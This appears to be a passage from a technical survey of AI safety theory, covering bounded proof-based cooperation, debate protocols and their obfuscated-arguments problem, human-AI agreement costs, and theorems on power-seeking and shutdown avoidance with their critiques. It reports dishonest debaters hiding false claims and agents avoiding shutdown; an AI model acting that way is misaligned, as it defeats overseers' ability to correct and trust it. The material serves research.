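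|---|---|---|---|
| From delegative inverse reinforcement learning to delegative reinforcement learning | The adviser's likeliest action is the best | The agent knows the rewards; the environment is a finite Markov decision process; the adviser never enters a trap | Regret shrinks with the 1/4 power of the horizon, instead of the 1/3 power when $\beta=t$ |
| From there to Hippocratic timeline-driven learning | The adviser never enters traps and sometimes acts optimally | The user makes calibrated forecasts | The AI only has to do no worse than the user alone |
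| From delegative reinforcement learning to avoiding catastrophe with a mentor | Finite lists of hypotheses and states; a safe adviser; known rewards | Advice carries over to similar situations; the agent knows a learnable class of policies | The agent only avoids catastrophe, nearly as well as the mentor, and asks more often |
| From avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards | Avoiding catastrophe is the only goal | Next states follow fixed probabilities, which satisfy the similarity assumption | Average regret shrinks very slowly when states have many dimensions |
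| From a mentor to no mentor | Someone is available to help | Inputs come from a fixed distribution | The bounds depend on how often the agent meets very unfamiliar inputs |

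## Replacing unlimited computation with limited computation

The bounds for Kosoy's agents and for those of Plaut and colleagues are stated in terms of rounds and requests for help, not computing time. Shannon's chess program showed that an unbounded solution can be useful decades before anyone can run a practical version, but not what happens to a theorem when computation is limited. Theorists have tried limiting computation in results about programs that cooperate, AI systems that debate and agents that try to agree, with very different outcomes.

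### Programs that read each other's code

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the players choose only once. Suppose they get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the other gets 0. Standard game theory predicts that both will defect, since defecting scores higher whatever the other player does.

Now suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code before choosing. One simple program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies get 2 points each, and neither programmer could gain by submitting a different program. But if one programmer adds a comment to the code, the programs no longer match and both defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, neither simulation ever finishes.

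*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied a program called FairBot. FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise it defects. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, since each seems to be waiting for the other. Let $A$ be the statement that the first cooperates and $B$ the statement that the second does. Their code guarantees that

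$$\Box A\rightarrow B\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Box B\rightarrow A,$$

where $\Box$ again means "there is a proof that". A proof of "$A$ and $B$" would give a proof of each, and then both programs would cooperate. The axioms therefore prove $\Box(A\wedge B)\rightarrow(A\wedge B)$, and by Löb's theorem they prove $A\wedge B$ itself. Both programs find this proof and cooperate. The theorem that obstructed tiling agents is what makes cooperation possible here.

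The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use different axioms, as long as both sets of axioms can prove everything that some common system proves, and that system can carry out this argument. This assumption is easier to justify than the one in the solution to the grain of truth problem, where all players had to share a single oracle.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 points when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This second proof needs an extra axiom, that the original axioms are consistent. Without it, PrudentBot couldn't prove that FairBot meets the requirement, because FairBot defects against such a program only when no proof of cooperation exists, and the consistency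 of the original axioms can't be proved from those axioms alone. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

A FairBot that searches through all proofs would never stop when there is no proof to find. Barasz and colleagues remarked that a version with a long enough limit on proof length would behave like the unlimited one. They appealed to versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which they described as well known to logicians, but wrote their own proofs for the unlimited version. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still uses the argument for unlimited search.

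### A limit on the length of proofs

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) works out the case of limited computation. Its FairBot$_k$ considers only proofs of at most $k$ characters, so $\Box\varphi$ becomes $\Box_k\varphi$, which means "$\varphi$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters". Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two of these programs would do against each other. All of them either expected both programs to find no proof and defect, or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

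Löb's theorem relies on the fact that if a statement has a proof, there is also a proof that it has one. Once length matters, this second proof may be too long. Critch writes $\mathcal E(k)$ for the number of characters that are enough to verify a proof of $k$ characters. The number $k$ itself also takes about $\log k$ digits to write down. His theorem concerns a statement $p(k)$ and a limit $f(k)$ that grows faster than $\mathcal E(c\log k)$ for every constant $c$:

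$$\text{if }\;\vdash\forall k\,\bigl(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k)\rightarrow p(k)\bigr),\;\text{ then }\;\vdash\forall k>\hat k,\;p(k)\;\text{ for some }\hat k.$$

The proof has to stay within this limit at every step. It uses a statement $\psi(k)$ that is equivalent to "if $\psi(k)$ has a proof of at most $g(k)$ characters, then $p(k)$". The function $g$ grows faster than $\log k$ but slowly enough that $\mathcal E(g(k))$ grows more slowly than $f(k)$.

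1. Suppose $\psi(k)$ has a proof of at most $g(k)$ characters. That proof, together with a verification that it exists, gives a proof of $p(k)$. For large $k$ the whole thing fits into $f(k)$ characters, so by the theorem's assumption $p(k)$ is true.
2. Step 1 shows that if $\psi(k)$ has a short enough proof, then $p(k)$ is true. This is just what $\psi(k)$ says, so step 1 is a proof of $\psi(k)$. It covers all large $k$ at once and has a fixed length.
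3. Applying this general proof to one particular $k$ adds only about $\log k$ characters. For large $k$ the result is shorter than $g(k)$, so $\psi(k)$ does have a short enough proof, and $p(k)$ follows.

For FairBot, $p(k)$ is the statement that two copies of FairBot$_k$ cooperate, and the limit is $k$. Critch expects $\mathcal E(k)$ to be roughly proportional to $k$ in proof systems designed for easy checking, so the limit only has to grow faster than $\log k$. Since $k$ grows faster than $\log k$ (when $k$ is $10^{100}$, $\log_2 k$ is about 332), two copies of FairBot$_k$ cooperate whenever $k$ is large enough.

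Critch also proves this for programs that aren't copies, if each extends its search when its opponent's code is long. For an opponent of $\ell$ characters, the extra length $G(\ell)$ must exceed $6f(2^\ell)$, where $f$ must now also grow more slowly than $k$. With $f(k)=(\log_2 k)^2$, the bound is $6\ell^2$, which is six million characters for an opponent of 1,000 characters. The theorem covers any two programs that cooperate whenever they find such a proof. It doesn't apply to PrudentBot, which cooperates only if a second condition is also met, though Critch expects that such agents also have versions that work with limited computation.

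The theorem limits the length of the proofs but not the time it takes to find them. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about $10^{170}$ texts of 100 characters, so a program that tried them all would take a finite but impractical amount of time. The theorem also doesn't establish how large $k$ has to be. Even so, step 3 implies that the proof FairBot needs is short, and a good theorem prover might find it without trying every text.

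### Debaters with unlimited computing power

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems argue for different answers, a person decides which won, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

To find out how much a weak judge could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power and proved that optimal play then gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent to point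 out flaws, the same judge could handle only NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

For example, suppose the question is how many primes there are below $2^{100}$. Alice states the total and the number in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one half, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in two, and so on. After about 100 rounds a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The range contains about $10^{30}$ numbers, but the judge only has to do some additions and subtractions and one primality test.

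The debaters have to do far more computation. Alice needs the exact counts, and Bob has to know which of her counts are wrong. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly $10^{15}$ steps for this range. They called the complexity results "analogies only" and didn't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

If the debaters have limited computing power, the liar may gain an advantage. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the alignment researcher Beth Barnes. Alice claims that a large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. She can do this without knowing the factors herself. A fast test shows Bob that the number isn't prime, but to find the false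 claim he would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. He has to guess, and will usually pick a range where Alice is right. This *obfuscated arguments problem* has also turned up in experiments.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument. The task is now a procedure of $T$ steps, some of which call for human judgment. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, for example, one step might be to exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice records the result of every step, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

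An honest debater has to do work roughly proportional to $T\log T$, and wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The judge needs the same number of human judgments however large $T$ is. Alice can no longer hide a false claim about prime factors inside a range, because she would have to list every possible factor, and that list would be far too long for a large number.

Human judgments also vary from person to person. To allow for this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that if the probabilities of the human answers change by at most $\varepsilon$, the probability of a positive final result changes by less than $K\varepsilon$. The honest debater then needs about $K^2T\log T$ steps and wins with probability at least $3/5$, and repeating the debate can raise that probability. The number of human judgments is proportional to $K^2$, so the protocol saves effort only if $K$ is much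 smaller than $\sqrt T$, which is 1,000 for a million steps.

A constant number of judgments can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge would need about 20 million judgments even for $K=1$. The version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked by computer uses different constants.

The 2023 theorems apply only when a person could check the whole argument given enough time. They don't cover an AI system that reaches the right answer in a way it can't write out step by step. The theorems also assume that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately.

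### Estimating where the error might be

The 2025 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues returns to short debates that examine only part of an argument. Alice, now the *prover*, divides her claim into $q$ subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each is to be true, which is easier than finding the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim. After $d$ levels, a human judges the last subclaim. Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she is wrong.

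In the example with prime factors, suppose exactly one of the ten claims is false. Bob can say so and give each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so on average she gains nothing. To gain on average, she would have to know where the factor is.

An honest Alice needs the further assumption that her argument is *$\rho$-stable*, which means that whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the main claim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. Suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Removing the majority requires overturning a quarter of the positive studies. If that quarter is chosen at random, each positive study has a 25% chance of being overturned and the majority is certain to disappear,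 so $\rho$ is 4. A proof in which all ten steps must be correct has $\rho=10$, because a single error at a randomly chosen step invalidates it.

The theorem, in the version of July 2026, has two parts:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can expect a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any Bob, however powerful. This holds for nearly all questions if both conditions do.
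- Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can keep her average payoff to at most $\Pr[\text{Alice is right}]/\rho^{d+1}+\eta$. This Bob can consult Alice's own algorithms, and his size is proportional to at most $q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2$, where $n$ is the length of the question.

The second part doesn't require stability, so although a correct argument may fail if it is unstable, false arguments still gain no advantage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider rejecting a correct argument safer than rewarding a false one.

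Every argument is $\rho$-stable for $\rho=q$, because the chance that at least one of $q$ answers is wrong is at most $q\varepsilon$. The stability condition is useful only when $\rho$ is sufficiently smaller than $q$. Telling an honest Alice from a dishonest one requires $\eta$ to be smaller than $1/\rho^{d+1}$, so the bound on Bob's size grows at least like $\rho^{2d}$. The full argument can have $q^d$ parts, so the bound gives a saving only if $\rho$ is less than $\sqrt q$. With $\rho=4$, as in the drug example, there would have to be at least 17 subclaims, and the factor $2^{3q}$ would be at least about $2\times10^{15}$, which only a very deep argument could offset.

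Another limitation of the theorem is that it shows a suitable Bob exists without providing a way to train him. The proof constructs him by repeatedly finding a test that distinguishes his estimates from the truth and then correcting them. Each correction requires the true answers, so nobody can run this procedure on questions that are too hard to answer.

An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to a mistake in its main theorem. Three of the co-authors found the mistake and repaired the theorem with the present definition, which uses the probability of error in each subclaim separately.

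| Version | Honest side | Dishonest side | Human judgment | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Unlimited | Unlimited | A polynomial-time algorithm takes the person's place | Optimal play gives the right answer to any question in PSPACE |
| 2023 | About $T\log T$ steps, or $K^2T\log T$ if judgments vary | Unlimited | A constant number of judgments, or about $K^2$ | The honest debater wins, always or with probability at least 3/5, if a person could check the whole argument |
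| 2025, honest Alice | Alice must be able to answer every subclaim | Bob may be unlimited | One judgment at the end of each debate | Alice's expected payoff is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ if her argument is stable |
| 2025, honest Bob | Bob may do more work than Alice, up to a stated bound | Alice uses algorithms from a fixed class | One judgment at the end of each debate | Alice gains little on average from wrong answers |

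### Doing without the second debater

Interactive proof theory has powerful theorems about a single prover convincing a weak verifier. Those theorems can fail when part of the computation is a black box, such as human judgment, which is why debate needs two sides. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two AI systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. They show that one system is enough if the final result stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the human answers change. In one of their protocols, the judge checks about $1/\varepsilon$ answers, or 100 if $\varepsilon$ is 1%, ignoring constants. This protocol is secure only against a dishonest system limited to polynomial time.

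Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every computation. If the result depends on every answer, the judge would have to check them all. Chen and colleagues' condition resembles stability and the limit on $K$, since all three restrict how much the result can depend on small errors in the answers used to compute it.

Assuming that debaters have unlimited computation is still useful for studying other resource requirements separately. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) return to this assumption in *Debate is efficient with your time* to study how many bits the judge has to read. If a circuit of $s$ logic gates can compute the answer, $\log_2 s+3$ bits are enough. For a million gates, this is about 23 bits. Twenty identify the gate Bob disputes, and the other three are that gate's output and its two inputs.

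### Alignment as reaching agreement

In debate, one side may be lying. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) considers the easier case where everyone cooperates, and asks how long it takes a person and an AI to agree about what the person wants.

In the model, a task has $D$ possible states, and a function $f$ gives each state a value between 0 and 1. Alice, the person, and Rob, the robot, have different priors over the states, and each can rule out some states that the other can't. They take turns sending messages, such as their current estimate of $f$, and each message lets the other rule out more states. They agree when

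$$\Pr\Bigl[\,\bigl|\mathbb E_{\text{Alice}}[f]-\mathbb E_{\text{Rob}}[f]\bigr|\le\varepsilon\Bigr]>1-\delta,$$

where both expectations take into account everything the agent has learned so far.

Robert Aumann proved that rational agents with a common prior can't agree to disagree. Scott Aaronson later showed that two such agents need only about $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages to reach approximate agreement, however many states there are. Nayebi drops the common prior, because an AI can't be expected to share one with everybody it works for. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, $N$ agents with unlimited computing power agree on $M$ tasks after at most

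$$O\Bigl(MN^2D+\frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}\Bigr)$$

messages, where $D$ is now the number of states in the largest task. The first term is the cost of reaching a common prior. As long as the agents disagree, some message will eventually surprise one of them and rule out states. After enough of these surprises, their beliefs must be consistent with a single prior. The agents adopt that prior and then use Aaronson's method, which accounts for the second term.

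For one person, one AI and one task, the bound is $O(D+1/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2))$ messages. With $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, the second term is 10,000. $D$ is about a million if 20 yes-or-no facts describe the task, and about a trillion if 40 do. If the person and the AI had a common prior from the start, they would need only about 1,000 messages in either case. The bound stays the same if they send "high", "medium" or "low" instead of exact numbers.

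### Agreement between limited agents

Nayebi then limits the agents' computing power. They can evaluate $f$ for any given state and sample from each other's priors, and each operation takes time. The messages now also contain random noise, as a simple model of obscured intentions. The proof needs this noise to smooth the messages. The noise can follow a bell-shaped distribution, but not a uniform distribution over an interval, whose edges are too sharp.

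An agent can no longer calculate exactly what a message implies, so it estimates this by sampling how the conversation could have gone. Each message adds another layer of samples, which puts the number of messages into the exponent. For one person, one AI and one task, the time is at most about

$$B^{4D}+B^{128/(\varepsilon\delta)^2},$$

multiplied by the cost of consulting both agents and leaving out a logarithmic factor. The number $B$ sets how finely the agents sample, and with $\varepsilon=1/2$ it has to be at least 80. Every additional state then multiplies the first term by about 41 million. If $\delta$ is also $1/2$, the second term is around $10^{3900}$. With ten states and the same settings, the bound for unlimited agents is only about 26 messages, ignoring constants.

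The agents need even more computation if an observer must be unable to tell their conversation from one between ideal agents. Nayebi's example has a single task with a single state, generous tolerances and a common prior. Even so, the bound on the number of samples and evaluations is about $10^{26{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, far more than the number of atoms in the universe.

This number is a poor measure of how hard agreement is. With only one possible state, both agents can evaluate $f$ there and get the same value, so they have nothing to disagree about. The bound is an upper limit on the time one protocol needs, and in this case it is far higher than necessary.

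Only a lower bound could show that such costs are unavoidable. The one in this version of the paper says that, for some tasks, any protocol must exchange at least on the order of

$$MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. The number of states doesn't appear in it, and for one person, one AI and one task it amounts to a handful of bits. It does support Nayebi's warning against trying to align an AI with a great many different people on a great many different tasks. The conclusion that large task spaces may make alignment impractical rests on the upper bounds, which a better protocol might reduce. Nayebi asks whether such protocols exist, and also whether harder examples would raise the lower bound.

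The paper suggests some ways to reduce the computation needed to reach agreement. If 40 yes-or-no facts are independent, for example, an agent can fix those it has learned and sample the others one at a time, so a sample takes about 40 steps even though there are a trillion states. Real tasks are unlikely to be this simple, but many may have some structure that helps. A common prior isn't enough by itself, as the example with one state shows.

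Agreement also guarantees less than winning a debate does. The model assumes that both agents report their estimates honestly, apart from the noise, and it doesn't cover what Rob does after they agree. Nayebi acknowledges that agents who don't cooperate may never agree.

### What the unlimited computation was for

Critch's result needed the fewest new assumptions because FairBot hardly used its unlimited search. The proof it was looking for was short, so a search limit high enough to include it changes nothing. In debate, the honest side used its unlimited power to find flaws that no known fast algorithm can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to replace that ability with an assumption about the argument. They first assumed that Alice can write it out in full, and later that it is stable.

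Nayebi's ideal agents used unlimited computation to work out what each message implied about the other's beliefs. Limited agents have to estimate this by sampling, and the general theorem assumes nothing about the task that would make sampling easier. The result still holds, but the agents need an enormous amount of computation. Assuming that facts are independent could reduce that amount, as assuming stability does for debate, if theorists can find a weaker form of independence that real tasks satisfy.

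## Replacing optimal agents with imperfect ones: theorems about power-seeking

Limited computation is only one reason why real agents fall short of ideal ones, so theorists also ask which conclusions about optimal agents hold for imperfect agents in general. They have studied this question most closely for an old informal claim that most goals give an agent a reason to keep running, acquire resources and keep its options open. For example, a robot can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off, and the same is true of almost any other task. Steve Omohundro developed this argument in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such aims, whatever else they want.

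"Most goals" has no clear meaning until someone specifies the possible goals and a way to count them. Alex Turner, who came to the question from his work on attainable utility preservation, made it tractable by studying small, deterministic Markov decision processes rather than arbitrary computable environments like those in AIXI's prior. In these, he counted the reward functions that make each action optimal.

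### Counting goals at a fork

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it is switched off for good. If it goes right, it enters a hall and can settle permanently in a red, green or blue room. The agent's objective is its average reward in the long run, so only the end state matters.

The rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in six of them, so going left is optimal in those six and going right in the other 18. Random rewards give the same proportion if they are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping the rewards of any two states leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Ignoring ties, each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4.

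A symmetry argument gives a weaker result without listing the cases. If an assignment makes "off" the best state, swapping the rewards of "off" and the red room makes the agent prefer to go right. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so at least as many assignments favour right as left.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, extended this argument to finite Markov decision processes in general, including those where actions have uncertain results. The *orbit* of a reward function $R$ contains every reward function that rearranges its values among the states. Let $L$ and $S$ be two sets of long-run behaviours available to the agent, each described by the share of time it spends in each state. Suppose that $L$ contains a copy of $S$, so that swapping some pairs of states turns $S$ into part of $L$. Suppose also that no other behaviour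 that could be best for some reward function uses the states in $L$ or $S$. Then in every orbit

$$\#\{R' : L \succ_{R'} S\}\;\ge\;\#\{R' : S \succ_{R'} L\},$$

where $L\succ_{R'}S$ means that $R'$ makes some behaviour in $L$ optimal and none in $S$. Any single action is optimal for some contrived goal, so the content of the theorem lies in the count.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to earn rewards from there on:

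$$\mathrm{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_R\bigl[V_R^*(s)-R(s)\bigr].$$

Here $V_R^*(s)$ is the most the agent can earn from $s$ under the reward function $R$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of $1/2$ and the hall has a power of $3/4$, the expected value of the best of three draws. At this fork, the action that is usually optimal also leads to more power. This isn't true at every fork, because power averages the size of rewards while the theorem counts reward functions. Turner and colleagues give an example in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions.

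Many models represent shutdown as a state with no exit, and the theorem implies that agents maximizing average reward tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal not to run straight into a ghost, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own score. However, the agent has to be farsighted. An agent that cared only about the next state would go right only half the time, because "off" and the hall would be equally likely to have the higher reward. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but don't prove, that farsighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

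### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of optimality. Their agent is any decision procedure $f$ with an adjustable parameter $\theta$, such as a reward function, and $f(X\mid\theta)$ is the probability that it brings about an outcome in the set $X$. The procedure is *retargetable* from $S$ to $L$ if, whenever it favours $S$, each of $n$ rearrangements of $\theta$ makes it favour $L$. The rearranged parameters must all be different and must belong to the set of parameters under consideration. In every orbit, it then follows that

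$$\#\{\theta' : f(L\mid\theta')>f(S\mid\theta')\}\;\ge\;n\,\#\{\theta' : f(L\mid\theta')<f(S\mid\theta')\}.$$

At the fork there are three such rearrangements, which swap the reward of "off" with that of the red, green or blue room. Each puts the highest reward in a different room, so no two produce the same assignment. At least three times as many assignments therefore favour right as left. This version covers more agents than the original theorem and reaches a stronger conclusion, since the original guaranteed only that left would not have a majority.

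An agent that always picks the *worst* end state is retargetable too, and it also goes right in 18 of the 24 cases. An agent that ignores its rewards and picks an end state at random is also retargetable, and it goes right with probability $3/4$ under every assignment. The tendency to go right comes from the number of outcomes on each side and requires no competence. But the random agent has no goals, so its behaviour is hardly evidence that goals lead to power-seeking. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that always goes left, because that agent is not retargetable.

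Theorists must now check whether a given procedure is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli do this for several procedures in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game that learning algorithms find difficult because rewards are rare. An algorithm called DQN explores too little to get out of the first room, so no change of rewards can make it leave. If a key in the first room is worth more than a sword elsewhere, an algorithm that can explore three more rooms will stay for the key, and swapping the two values makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable, since people want systems they can direct to many tasks.

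The condition on the set of parameters matters. If designers only used reward functions that ranked "off" highest, each of these swaps would produce a reward function outside that set, and the theorem would give no reason to expect the agent to go right.

### Goals that fit the training

A trained agent may not pursue the reward its designers used. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that it learns some goal, which they represent as a reward function. They call a goal *training-compatible* if the agent's behaviour during training was optimal for it. For example, a program learned to play the game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. Getting the coin and reaching the end were both training-compatible goals. When researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and ran to the end.

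Suppose a trained agent enters a new situation where it can either accept shutdown or carry on, and from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. If the agent also couldn't reach the new states during training, their rewards had no effect on its behaviour then. Swapping those rewards therefore turns one training-compatible goal into another.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards are never negative, and that the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. It can collect other rewards repeatedly by returning to the same state. Such a state $s$ qualifies for their argument if the expected number of visits, with later visits discounted, is greater than one:

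$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbf 1(s_t=s)\Bigr]>1.$$

For example, if the agent reaches a state at the fifth step and stays there, the sum is $\gamma^4/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 6.6 when $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.125 when $\gamma=0.5$. If shutdown is optimal, its reward must exceed that of every qualifying state, and if its reward is swapped with that of any one of them, shutdown is no longer optimal. With $n$ qualifying states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals, or 90% when $n=9$.

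The conclusion is as strong as before and now covers trained agents, but it depends heavily on the added assumptions. Assuming that rewards are never negative excludes an agent that would prefer shutdown because every available state has a negative reward. More importantly, the agent's goal is drawn at random from the training-compatible set, and training does not constrain the rewards that determine whether it accepts shutdown. For this choice, the goal is as random as it was in the model without training. Krakovna and Kramar list both the random draw and the complete change of situation among the assumptions they hope others will relax. The CoinRun example suggests that learned goals are less random than this, because the program kept pursuing something that had coincided with success in training.

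### Without rewards for states

Philosophers have dropped a different assumption, that a goal is a sum of rewards for the states of a Markov decision process. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow randomly chooses how strongly the agent desires each way the world could turn out. The strength of each desire is independent of the others, and no outcome is favoured in advance. In a one-off decision, such an agent is as likely to prefer act $A$ to act $B$ as the reverse.

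This is consistent with the result at the fork, where going right is optimal three times in four. The agent there has four complete plans, each equally likely to be better or worse than any other, and three of them begin by going right. Gallow finds biases towards choices that allow more choices later, preserving one's desires, and acts that leave less to chance, but no general bias towards survival, acquiring resources or improving one's own intelligence.

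These biases can conflict. Suppose that going left now offers two certain outcomes, while going right offers three plans, each of which could lead to any of a very large number of outcomes. The expected value of each plan on the right is then close to average. The agent goes left whenever at least one of the two certain outcomes is better than average, which happens three-quarters of the time. If the plans on the right also had certain outcomes, it would go left only two-fifths of the time. Gallow, in a reply to critics, called it a difficult question which bias is stronger in a particular decision. The theorem of Turner and colleagues doesn't settle this example, because the right side contains no copy of the certain outcomes on the left.

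In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) measures power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. The agent maximizes expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random in a way that treats all outcomes alike and excludes only complete indifference. If one position lets the agent bring about every distribution that a second does, and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the second's range in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

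Many pairs of positions have no such ranking, because which one gives more useful power depends on what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can veto an outcome, leaving each of the others with probability $1/3$. In the other, it can raise one outcome's probability to $1/2$, leaving each of the others with $1/6$. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the rest prefers the veto, because it avoids the bad outcome for certain rather than with probability $5/6$. An agent that wants one particular outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a chance of $1/2$ rather than $1/3$.

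Tarsney thinks the theory predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome would help with almost any goal. It may predict little about an agent with many rivals, because seeking power is then risky and takes a lot of resources.

| Result | What it drops | What it requires | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Arbitrary computable environments | A finite Markov decision process and an optimal agent | At least as many rearranged goals favour the larger set of options |
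| Turner and Tadepalli | Optimality | Retargetability | At least $n$ times as many settings favour the larger set |
| Krakovna and Kramar | The agent's goal is the designers' reward function | A random goal that fits the training, farsightedness, rewards that are never negative, and a completely new situation | At least $n/(n+1)$ of these goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown |
| Gallow | Rewards for states | An ideally rational agent whose desires are random and independent | Biases towards later choices and certainty, but not towards survival or resources |
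| Tarsney | Rewards for states | An agent that maximizes expected utility, with a random utility function | A bias towards more power, where power can rank the options |

### The assumption that remained

All five results count possible goals or draw them at random. Turner and colleagues' theorem holds for every reward function and its rearrangements, and doesn't depend on which of them an agent is likely to have. Someone who uses the theorem to predict behaviour by treating the rearrangements as equally likely is adding an assumption about which goals are likely. Turner and colleagues pointed this out, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

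Thorstad (2026) makes this gap a central objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. His example is a man who could help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Of the 24 ways to rearrange the values he places on these outcomes, 18 have him value a crime most, the same proportion as at the fork. Yet we wouldn't conclude that he came close to becoming a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign those values at random. Thorstad argues that, likewise, the large number of possible harmful goals doesn't mean that training is likely to produce one.

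The count also depends on how the theorist divides up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If there are ten such states at the fork, they contain the best outcome in 10 cases out of 13, so most goals now favour going left. If this seems absurd because the Dreamland states are so similar, then the agent doesn't value them independently, and the same may be true of the three rooms on the right.

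A preference for power also doesn't show that an agent would harm people to get it. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it because he has other values too. Tarsney notes that one person's power, as he defines it, needn't reduce anyone else's. For example, if everyone in a group accepts the first pizza topping anyone suggests, each person has absolute power over the order. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that even resistance to shutdown doesn't follow from the usual argument without substantial further assumptions.

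Neural networks give a reason to distrust the count. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay about the worry that AI systems will secretly scheme against people, compares such counting with an argument that networks can't generalize. Suppose a network is trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Almost every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers nearly everywhere else, so one picked at random would almost certainly fail. Networks learn to add anyway because their training favours some functions over others, and it may favour some goals in the same way.

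Turner has come to agree. In their 2022 paper, he and Tadepalli had already warned that reward changes a network during training but doesn't guarantee that it will pursue reward afterwards. He later classed both of his power-seeking papers as irrelevant counting arguments and regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the theorems. He still thinks the theorems are informative about systems that choose actions for their consequences, and he still worries about people deliberately building AI agents for large projects.

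Defenders have several replies. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who has used counting arguments about deceptive AI, accepts that counting functions is invalid but says he meant to count the settings of a network's parameters. Counting those settings is closer to what training does, but according to Turner, he and Hubinger agree that nobody understands them well enough to make the argument work. *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the usual argument as holding only "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome. On that reading, the disagreement is about whether training provides such a reason.

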